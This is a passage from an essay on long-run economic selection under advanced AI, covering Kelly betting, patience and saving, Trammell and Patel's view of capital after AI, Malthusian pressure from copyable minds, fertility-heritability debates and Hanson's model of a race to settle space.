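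Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves in the same way, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will eventually own everything, but if nobody maximises this, inaccurate forecasters can survive (recounted in Sandroni, 2000, *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*). Sandroni then let people choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient people the accurate ones take all the wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to any economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, and found that only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because they also affect how much people save.

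Real markets are far from complete, since nobody sells insurance against every war or failed technology. In incomplete markets, traders with wrong beliefs can outlast traders with accurate ones. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Sensible traders see that it is a bad buy, so they save less and spend more now. This is their best choice given the price, but the optimists save more, and the sensible traders vanish from the market. In the same way, a Reinvestor that badly overestimated the returns on its factories could outlast a well-informed Reviewer.

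The theorems also assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly, so it is doubtful that the theorems apply to an economy that AI is expanding at 30 per cent a year.

Software already does much of the world's trading, and its owners must decide how it should learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two approaches. A *Bayesian* program starts with a set of models of the world and gives more weight to those that predict well. A *no-regret* program assumes much less and is designed to keep its *regret* small, which is the amount by which the logarithm of its wealth falls short of the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed portfolio, chosen in hindsight, would have produced.

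If the true model is among those the Bayesian considers, the no-regret program's share of wealth falls to zero, even though its regret grows only with the logarithm of time. For example, if its regret grows as half the logarithm of the number of rounds, the Bayesian would be about 100 times as rich after 10,000 rounds. But if every model the Bayesian considers is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian's share falls to zero instead. Tiny random mistakes in its updating have the same effect.

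Equal access to AI would remove much of this difference between principals, since they could all use the best available forecasts. They would then differ mainly in how much they saved and how often they overruled those forecasts on a hunch.

### When boldness loses

Aggressive actors are often willing to take large risks, and a risk that has a positive average return can still ruin an actor that keeps taking it. Suppose a principal can repeatedly make an even-odds bet that either doubles its stake or loses 60 per cent of it. The average gain is 20 per cent a round. If the principal stakes everything each time, a win doubles its holdings and a loss multiplies them by 0.4, so one of each leaves it with 80 per cent of what it had. Its typical holdings therefore shrink by about 11 per cent a round.

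After 100 rounds, such bettors would hold, on average, more than 80 million times what they started with. A few enormous winners would account for nearly all of that average, while about nine in ten bettors would have less than they started with.

| Share of holdings staked each round | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round | Typical holdings after 100 rounds, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
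| One-sixth | 3.3% | 2.5% | about 1,150 |
| One-third | 6.7% | 3.3% | about 2,500 |
| Two-thirds | 13.3% | 0% | 100 |
| Everything | 20% | −10.6% | 0.001 |

A stake of one-third gives the fastest typical growth. This follows the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956 and which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Staking half the Kelly amount reduces growth by only about a quarter, while staking double the Kelly amount eliminates it. A principal that is unsure of the odds should therefore lean towards a smaller stake.

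This gives the Reviewer some protection against reckless rivals, but the protection may come late if there are many of them. If a thousand principals each staked everything on separate bets, the luckiest would probably have more than 400,000 times its starting wealth after 100 rounds. By round 600, even the luckiest would probably have less than it started with. Before then, an early winner might have used its wealth to change the rules or attack its neighbours.

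Paying out too much can ruin a firm, just as betting too much can. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner, who studied firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends discounted. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve have some chance of surviving forever.

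### Waiting to spend and waiting to invest

A principal that is patient about spending keeps its money invested and gets richer. If it instead delays investing, its wealth stays the same while its rivals grow.

Suppose the Reviewer's assembly wants ten years to decide what its resources are for, while rivals that start with the same wealth grow at 30 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If the Reviewer keeps its money in the same investments as its rivals and spends an extra 1 per cent of its wealth each year on deliberation, it will finish about 10 per cent behind them. If it halts all growth until the assembly decides, each rival will be about 20 times as rich. Growing at its rivals' rate afterwards would not close the gap.

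| Rivals' growth rate | How much richer rivals become during a one-year halt | During a ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | 1.35 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 30% | 1.35 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |

A one-year halt at 30 per cent growth loses as much growth as a ten-year halt at 3 per cent. Institutions that learned to take their time in a slow economy could therefore lose a great deal before they noticed that delay had become more harmful. The losses can be even larger when rivals are claiming things nobody owns yet, as in a race to launch spacecraft.

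A patient philanthropist who cares about people a century from now as much as people today may do more good by investing a fortune and giving it away later, provided that good uses for it remain and the trustees keep to its purpose. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on wealth after AI, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly.

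American law requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. When investments earn 5 per cent, a foundation that obeys this rule stops growing. If they earned 30 per cent, it would still grow by about 25 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the minimum to become almost meaningless unless lawmakers raise it.

### How much influence does present spending cost?

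Most people want comforts for themselves and their families as well as influence over the distant future. Christiano lists this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In his example, an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans with the other 99 per cent spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of that spending is 1 unit against 9.9, or about 9 per cent, and Christiano would not be too surprised if it ended up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1. A Pure Expansionist with an obedient AI would have the same advantage over people who also spend on comforts.

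Christiano regards this as a one-time gain for the AI, because once the humans have set aside their tenth, they can invest it as well as the AI invests its own resources. In Ramsey's model, by contrast, patient families keep increasing their share of the wealth.

The difference lies in what people are assumed to want. Of the households that discount at 1 and 3 per cent, the patient one has in effect set aside 10 per cent of its starting wealth for spending after year 230, and the impatient one only 0.1 per cent. That accounts for the entire 99-to-1 split. For any later date the amounts are smaller but the ratio is larger, so the patient household's advantage never stops growing. Christiano's humans have some concern for the long run that does not fade with distance, so the share they set aside for it remains a tenth however far off the date, and they can never fall behind by more than a factor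 of ten.

A Reviewer could use this to limit its losses by putting half its wealth in a fund that reinvested everything. It could then spend the other half freely without ever falling behind an equally skilled Reinvestor by more than a factor of two. The assembly would have to leave the fund alone for centuries, even during emergencies and after elections.

Dai called Christiano's treatment of the problem "too glib", because people who thought carefully might wish they had given the long run far more weight all along. Even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Dai was also unsure that the loss would happen only once, since people do not always value time consistently, and someone who always plans to start saving next year will fall further behind every year. Christiano replied that he also worries about people who do not understand or care about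 the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to damage it.

Christiano also suggested that a majority could take back even the one-time gain, for instance by taxing savers. In the example with 5 per cent interest, an annual tax of 2 per cent on the patient household's wealth would slow its growth to match the other household's. The tax works only if the majority has power over the saver and the saver cannot move its wealth elsewhere.

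### When capital no longer needs workers

If patience were as powerful as these models imply, a few thrifty dynasties should already own most of the world. A family whose wealth grew two percentage points faster each year than its neighbours' would be about 400 times as rich as them after three centuries. Trammell and Patel think this hasn't happened partly because heirs periodically squander fortunes and founders of new firms build new ones. They also think saving has tended to offset its own effect on inequality. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so as owners accumulate capital, they earn less on each unit of it, while labour becomes scarcer relative to capital and wages rise. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this explanation, at least for the United States, because it finds that capital has been a poor substitute for labour.

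Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics would end this correction. Robots could use the extra hammers, so capital would remain valuable as it accumulated. Founders would no longer disrupt old fortunes, because investors would own the AI systems that acted as entrepreneurs. An heir who squandered a fortune could not earn it back by working. The world's wealth would then go to those who started richest, saved the most, followed the Kelly rule most closely when investing, and were best able to bind themselves and their heirs to these habits.

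The rich would probably also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel cite evidence from Thomas Piketty that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and most small investors cannot buy into these firms. Someone with an early stake in a successful AI company might therefore build wealth faster than a more patient saver who could buy only public shares.

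In one respect, people would fare better in this future than in Ramsey's. If capital keeps earning a high return, anyone who owns some and spends less than it earns will get richer, even if their share of total wealth shrinks. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and they would have nothing to compound.

Trammell and Patel recommend unusually risky investments for people who start with little and care about their share. Most who follow this advice will lose their money, but a poor saver who invests as sensibly as the rich can never catch up with them. Someone who cares only about having enough has no reason to take that risk.

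Critics have mostly attacked the economics. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share of income would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task or capital kept growing without limit. For capital to grow without limit, investments must always earn enough to replace worn-out equipment and reward savers for waiting, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Scarce land could push returns below that level, as could rapid progress, which makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might instead settle at 60 or 70 per cent.

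Albrecht's argument is a serious objection to the prediction that labour income will become negligible. But if accumulation stops because returns have fallen, the most patient still own the capital, as Becker's theorem describes. The argument mainly changes the estimate of how much everyone else can earn by working.

A commenter on *Capital in the 22nd Century* doubts that today's rich would keep their lead, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and investors who don't understand them may miss the best opportunities. The commenter expects AI systems to benefit from this at humans' expense. If every AI obeyed its owner, the gains would instead go to the owners of the best-informed AI. A patient fund that bought a bit of everything in 2026 and never changed its holdings could lose out to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic arguments about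 AI often depend on unstated key assumptions.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that while workers still matter, such a tax would hurt them, because investors would build fewer of the machines that make labour productive. Trammell and Patel accept that it would slow growth, but see hardly any other way to limit inequality once labour no longer matters. They also expect capital to become harder to tax. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax rate. If the investor reinvests all the interest from both in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the first after about eight years at 5 per cent interest, but within a year at 100 per cent. A tax also works only if a government is strong enough to collect it.

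Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as foundations must. In the example with 5 per cent interest, a minimum of 3 per cent would make the two households grow equally fast. But they note that people might meet the requirement by spending on things that resemble investment, such as research. The Pure Expansionist could comply most easily, since whatever it buys for its own enjoyment also helps it to expand.

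## Population growth that eats up surplus

The analysis so far assumes that a fixed number of people live off each fortune. If that number grows faster than the fortune, the people sharing it get poorer even if the fortune grows.

The economist Thomas Malthus thought that population growth kept workers poor. In the Malthusian model, people with more than they need to subsist raise more children. The extra people have to live off the same land, so income per head falls. The population stops growing once income is back at subsistence, where births only just replace deaths.

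Suppose a valley's yearly harvest, measured in rations, is A times the square root of its population N. Then:

> income per head = A / √N

If A is 100 and subsistence is one ration, the valley supports 10,000 people. A better plough then raises A to 120. Everyone gets 1.2 rations at first, so families grow until the population reaches 14,400. The harvest is then 44 per cent larger than before the new plough, but each person is back to one ration.

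Income per head can still rise as long as output grows faster than population, as it has for about two centuries. Bostrom says population has lagged behind because couples can have only about one child a year, each child takes some fifteen years to mature, and most people don't want as many descendants as possible. If they did, they would be eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. Bostrom calls this situation an "evolutionary disequilibrium", because people's evolved desires no longer lead them to have as many children as they could support.

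Hanson expects population growth to use up the surplus eventually. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, in a galaxy with about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so growth in output must slow down. Some groups would still want large families, and unless "strong central controls" stopped them, their growing numbers would push income per head down to near subsistence. Hanson thinks our descendants would be basically happy in that world, but would look back on the present as a brief "dreamtime" in which people could act on false beliefs and still get by. The limit on output growth is hard to dispute, but the prediction of near-subsistence incomes assumes that some groups will keep having large families and retain their members for a very long time.

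### Workers that are easy to copy

Copyable minds would not have the biological limits that Bostrom describes. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is about *uploads*, computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether she has copies. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money for its own computer and body. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or training, so it can start work at once and accept a similar offer itself.

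If lawyers can copy themselves, more copies appear and the wage falls as long as it is higher than the least that such a lawyer will accept. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones could fill the whole market, provided they didn't conspire to keep wages up.

Hanson later wrote a book about this economy, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus any premium needed to make workers compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs 1,000 a year and training costs 100,000 a year in total. The wage would be 11,000 plus the premium if ten copies shared the training, and 1,010 plus the premium if 10,000 did.

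A biological human competing for the same job might be unable to live on that. The argument doesn't depend on uploads, since AI systems are also easy to copy. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson expects machines to raise human wages while they do only the few jobs they are best at, then lower wages once they can do most jobs. The research group Epoch AI thinks new technology could keep wages up for some time, but finds it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below subsistence, once technology improves more slowly and land and energy are the main constraints.

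Settling space would bring only temporary relief. If settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume within their reach would grow with the cube of time. Bostrom points out that exponential population growth outpaces any such expansion. A population that doubled every year would grow about 10³⁰-fold in a century, while the volume within reach would grow only a million-fold between year 1 and year 100, so resources per head would fall by a factor of roughly 10²⁴.

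Slower reproduction only postpones the problem. After t years the volume grows at a rate of 3/t, or 3 per cent a year in year 100, 1 per cent in year 300 and 0.1 per cent in year 3,000. So a population that tried to keep growing at any steady rate would eventually run short.

### Who has to share

Adding copies makes an owner poorer only if the copies have a claim on the owner's property. An owned AI system has no more claim than a tractor does. Hanson's 1994 essay briefly compares loyal AIs of human ability to a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and remarks that the owner would have hardly any reason to work. The Reinvestor would keep adding copies until another one earned no more than it cost to run. Wages would collapse, and the income would go to whoever owned the hardware, energy and land that the copies needed.

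Hanson expects that even in an economy of uploads, most people who don't copy themselves will get richer if they own a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. People with only their wages would lose, however few children they had.

Owners themselves face Malthusian pressure only if they multiply and divide their resources among the new owners. They could do this by having heirs, by uploading and copying themselves, or by founding organisations that control their own resources. A state that founds self-governing colonies, for example, has to give them control of some resources. A firm that opens a branch doesn't divide its resources in this way, because it still owns the branch.

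Suppose four groups each start with 100 owners and 10,000 units, and the holdings of each group grow at 4 per cent a year, compounded continuously:

| Yearly growth in number of owners | Owners after a century | Group's holdings | Holdings per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 546,000 | 5,460 |
| 2% | 739 | 546,000 | 739 |
| 4% | 5,460 | 546,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 14,841 | 546,000 | 37 |

All four groups still have equal shares of the total. The fastest-growing group has made its own members poor without taking anything from the others. It would probably do even worse in practice, because 14,841 people spend more than 100 people would and so have less to reinvest.

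Multiplying therefore increases wealth only if the new members earn more than they cost. Hanson expects that, among uploads, those too reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. Those who copy themselves because they like having copies would become more numerous for a while, but would eventually lose both wealth and population share to lineages that copy only when it is profitable. A Pure Expansionist that measured success in copies of itself would have to limit its copying to win. The Reviewer could earn similar returns by investing in AI labour, without adding citizens.

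A group can also gain power by growing in number, even if it earns nothing. If two groups start with 100 voters each and one doubles every year, it will have 99 per cent of the votes after seven years, and could then vote itself the other group's property. Hanson notes that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes in a world where voters can be copied.

Welfare programmes have a similar weakness. Bostrom argues that a programme guaranteeing uploads a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt if uploads could reproduce without limit. If recipients doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year, while even an economy that doubled every year would have only twice the output to support them. A Reviewer that gave every copy a vote and an income would risk its whole fortune.

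### Farmers and foragers

Assadi claims that farming spread because farmers outnumbered foragers, and that farmers were less healthy. Researchers have tested both claims.

Skeletal evidence mostly supports the claim about health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found evidence of declining height in 14 analyses of populations from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients and more infectious disease in settled communities. In some regions, however, people stayed the same height or grew taller. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a growing body of research that finds less distinct differences between foragers and farmers in many places. The simple Malthusian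 model predicts that farmers would end up no better off than foragers, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would be worse off.

Farmers from Anatolia and the Aegean began moving into Europe about 8,600 years ago, and the farming frontier advanced at about a kilometre a year. Ancient DNA shows that ancestry from these farmers came to exceed 75 per cent across Neolithic Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the expansion and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. The simulations matched the data only if farmers and foragers rarely had children together and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year.

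Foragers could therefore have taken up farming, as those in Anatolia had, but in most of Europe few seem to have done so. So even where the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the weaker side may not copy the winning strategy.

Replacement on this scale could happen without a massacre. LaPolice and colleagues assumed that farmers lived at twenty times the density of foragers. If farmers filled a valley at that density and peacefully absorbed every forager in it, the foragers would contribute only about 5 per cent of the valley's ancestry. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, used 67 ancient genomes to estimate that the farmers' breeding population was about five times the foragers'. At that ratio, the foragers would contribute about 17 per cent. Forager ancestry would also build up as farmers mixed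 with locals in one valley after another. LaPolice and colleagues warn that an expansion driven mainly by migrants need not replace most of the local ancestry.

Tsoupas and colleagues found only limited competition between foragers and farmers, and more mixing the longer they lived near each other. In some places they coexisted for thousands of years. Farming reached Denmark only about 5,900 years ago, and *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* reports that the population changed more than once after that. A way of life can evidently survive for a long time beside a more numerous one, but foraging eventually disappeared from Europe.

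### Richer people, fewer children

The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing Hanson's book at Econlib, accepts the Malthusian model for copyable minds but calls it "a colossal failure for centuries" in describing biological humans. Singapore, for example, is one of the most prosperous countries in Asia, but its fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year.

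The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world has probably fallen below replacement fertility, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman after allowing for deaths in poorer countries. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier and more than a billion lower than in the United Nations' central projection. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report that 219 of 236 countries have their own downward fertility trends, none of which is levelling off. They add that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

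Fertility recoveries have been weak so far. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where fertility was below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5.

### Will large families inherit the earth?

The main argument that the decline will reverse itself is that people from large families tend to have larger families themselves. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, borrowed an equation that breeders use to predict how a trait will change:

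> change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of births per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child is born into. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in family size that genetic differences account for. Most studies of modern populations put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

θ is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. If half of all women had no children and half had four, the average woman would have two, but every child would come from a family of four. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, which makes θ exactly one more than f. The equation then adds 0.3 births per woman every 30 years, whether fertility starts at 1 or 2.

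A country that started at 1.6 births per woman would reach about 2.45 after 85 years, close to the 2.46 that Collins and Page project for Europe by 2100. For the world, they project 2.21 births per woman and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the UN's model. They put the chance that world population will stabilise this century at less than 5 per cent, but accept that cultural change could make fertility rise faster or more slowly.

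Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the equation makes fertility rise constantly in countries that have finished the shift to small families. In developed countries over the past half century, it has not. Their own model has two types of women, with high and low fertility, and lets daughters switch type for any reason, genetic or cultural. If daughters of low-fertility mothers never switch, the population grows in the long run only if:

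> share of daughters who stay high-fertility × daughters per high-fertility woman > 1

A group whose women average 1.2 daughters and which keeps 80 per cent of them retains 0.96 daughters per woman, so without converts it shrinks. Arenberg and colleagues also give an example with converts, in which low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters and a quarter of those daughters become high-fertility. The population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation. If the high-fertility group kept 85 per cent of its daughters, the population would grow by about 4 per cent a generation, so a small change in retention can determine whether a population grows or shrinks.

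Groups with very large families can lose many more of their children to defection and still grow. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that Hanson and Bostrom both cite, have historically averaged nine children per woman. That is about 4.5 daughters each, so the group would grow even if three-quarters of those daughters left.

Arenberg and colleagues doubt that such families will last. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 and found that fertility fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups into which they divided India's population. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

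Recent data favour Arenberg and colleagues. World fertility has already fallen to about 2.2 children per woman, the level Collins and Page expected at the end of the century. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson also finds it suspicious that selection should reverse the decline now, when it had no visible effect of that kind during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. A co-author of the heritability paper replied in the comments that anyone offering a cultural explanation has to show how culture can keep counteracting selection, whose effect accumulates over time.

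A century is too short to settle this. Suppose a group starts as 1 per cent of the population and doubles every 25 years while everyone else's numbers stay constant. It would be only 14 per cent of the population after a century and would need about 166 years to become a majority. Falling fertility in the meantime doesn't rule out such a group's eventual success, and rapid growth today doesn't guarantee it, since the group would have to keep its birth rate and its members for six or seven generations.

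Copyable minds could go through the same process much faster. A hundred human generations take about 3,000 years, but a hundred rounds of monthly copying would take just over eight years. The slow response of human populations is therefore weak evidence that selection would be slow among uploads.

### Limits on copying

Unlike a child, each new copy needs a computer and electricity, which a government could license or tax. An obedient AI also wouldn't copy itself unless its owner wanted it to. But uploads and heirs have their own wishes, so norms or laws would have to restrain them.

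Hanson prefers a tax on copies to a ban, with the proceeds paid to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. He concedes that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warns that a ban in one country would only delay the technology unless other countries joined, and that people might copy themselves in secret.

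A commenter on *This is the Dream Time* doubts that everyone will be free to reproduce. The commenter thinks authorities will probably limit reproduction where population growth causes trouble, especially for themselves, and leave it unrestricted where few people want many descendants. Crowded, poor regions could then exist alongside rich ones with stable populations.

The Reviewer could protect its citizens' income without a worldwide agreement by limiting how many copies each citizen makes and refusing to support copies made elsewhere. Its neighbours' population growth would then harm it only if those neighbours outbid it for scarce land and energy, outvoted it in a shared government, or took what it had by force.

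## The race for unclaimed resources in space

An actor that saves slowly falls behind gradually and usually keeps what it has, but in a race for things that nobody owns, whoever comes second may get nothing. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) estimates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. They contain at least a thousand billion billion stars, and as far as anyone knows, nobody owns any of them.

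If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the Pure Expansionist might win nearly all the unclaimed resources in space by pursuing nothing but expansion. Hanson used a model in 1998 to explain why this could happen. Replies to the model depend mostly on how much faster a settler can travel by burning more resources and how many stops it has to make.

### Why the frontier spends everything on moving on

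In Hanson's model, settlers send out *seeds*, probes that can build a colony from local materials. The seeds travel to *oases*, places such as stars where useful resources are concentrated. A colony grows at its oasis and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. Settlers start with varied aims, colonies act independently, and the process continues for many generations.

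The average number of surviving seeds that each colony sends on to the next set of oases is:

> G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

A seed travels a distance x at speed v, and T is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v, so the colony spends T − x/v growing before it launches. R is the resources it has by then, after building its launch equipment, and C is the resources needed to make one seed, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive on average.

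The lineages at the front are those that solve this problem:

> maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

x/T is a lineage's average speed, including its stops. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. If G were above 1 at the front, settlers there would multiply, and some could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. At a stable front, therefore, exactly one seed from each colony survives on average.

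Suppose seeds fly 10 light years at half the speed of light and one in 100 survives. Only the length of the stay varies:

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Surviving seeds (G) | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 25% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 17% |

Settlers who leave after 10 years soon die out. Those who stay for 40 years multiply tenfold in each generation, but they take 6,000 years to cover 1,000 light years. Settlers who stay for 20 years cover that distance 2,000 years sooner.

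A colony that spent a tenth of its resources on comforts could launch only 90 seeds after 20 years, instead of 100. If each generation did the same, the loss would compound, and after 100 generations the lineage would have about one colony at the front for every 38,000 of its rivals'. It could launch as many seeds as its rivals by staying nearly a year longer at each oasis, but it would then reach the hundredth about 90 years late.

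The same pressure affects how settlers design their seeds. Suppose the risk per light year is constant and settlers must launch 100 seeds for one to survive the trip. If the seeds were twice as tough, 10 launches would be enough, so settlers would be willing to spend up to ten times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers want only what they can use quickly, so the model doesn't predict that they will destroy everything, and it doesn't estimate what fraction they would destroy. A slower wave of settlers could later live on what the first wave left behind, but if it moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half as much space.

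Hanson's later chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life at the frontier as tough and without luxuries, though its inhabitants might still find it worthwhile. Hanson is fairly cautious about this scenario, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that the chapter's assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

### Racing first and building later

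The main reply to Hanson, from 2012, compares a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives to one that only wants to expand. The first can race just as hard as the second until it has claimed the most distant places it can reach, and start creating happy lives afterwards.

The Reinvestor's probes would need a few extra instructions about what to build at the end. A probe must already carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so these instructions might enlarge its data by only one part in a billion. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Pure Expansionist had covered 10 billion light years, the Reinvestor would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Luck would matter far more than that, since a probe may hit a rock or find the next star slightly further away.

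Even a tiny handicap would matter if the race went on forever. If the two sides started 10 light years apart and could travel a trillion trillion light years, the slower one would end up a trillion light years behind, and its rival would surround it. But space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, are already unreachable. Selection for faster expansion can therefore act only over a limited distance.

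That part of the reply depends on the standard theory of dark energy, which physicists think is driving the acceleration. Ord notes that the theory fits current measurements well but is not settled. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the race could last much longer and small handicaps could add up.

The goal of building happy lives must also last through the journey. An AI can correct errors in its instructions by comparing several copies, so its goals could pass through many generations unchanged. This protects against accidental changes, but a colony of thinking beings could still choose to change its goals.

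As fewer unclaimed places remain, extra speed captures less, so the Reinvestor can stop burning resources to go faster. The Pure Expansionist might continue, but it would mostly be using up resources it already owns.

Hanson agreed that patient settlers could end up with a large share of the resources if they first raced as hard as everyone else, but warned that this would take much foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human. If every AI obeyed its owner, the owner would need only enough self-control to give the right orders at the start.

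Hanson had already allowed for something similar in his chapter. A lineage can stay competitive at the front even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers behind to develop an oasis. Those settlers would spread to neighbouring oases and make the region "lively and full". Selection works against leaving anyone behind, but only weakly, because doing so hinders the lineage very little. Long after the front has passed, the inhabitants would mostly be descendants of whichever lineages had left settlers behind, provided they could hold the territory against newcomers. A Pure Expansionist whose colonies all moved on would leave most of its conquests empty.

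### How much speed can money buy?

The reply works only if the Reinvestor can keep up without burning most of what it captures. The researcher Anders Sandberg calculated the cost of speed. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows that the probes' speed is:

> v = c × √(1 − f²)

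Here c is the speed of light. The formula follows from Einstein's relation between mass and energy. A moving probe's total energy is γ times its energy at rest, where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If the group puts all its material into the launch, γ equals 1/f, and solving for v gives the formula.

The probes must also slow down when they arrive. With a perfect engine, a probe launched at 87 per cent of light speed needs a total mass 3.7 times that of its cargo, and one launched at 99.5 per cent needs about 20 times. The table shows what 1,000 tonnes of material could do:

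| Share of material burned at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years behind a light ray after a million light years | Tonnes of cargo delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1.3 million | 564 |
| 50% | 87% | 155,000 | 134 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 50 | 0.05 |

Burning 90 per cent instead of 50 shortens the journey by about 13 per cent but delivers less than a twentieth as much cargo. The next step saves about half a per cent and delivers a hundredth as much. A settler who only wants a reasonable trip would stop well before this, but if the first to arrive takes everything, half a per cent could still decide who wins.

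Interstellar dust and gas limit how fast a probe can travel, because they hit a fast probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a probe shaped like a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster, but some limit would remain. Once both sides reached it, neither could gain speed by burning more fuel.

Racing at high speed might also use very little of the resources at stake. Sandberg's figures imply that the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed. This is an upper limit set by physics, since it assumes nearly perfect technology, including the complete conversion of matter into energy. But it suggests that settlers need not burn most of each system to keep pace. Sandberg concludes that large-scale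 settlement need not waste a significant share of resources, though early conflict still could.

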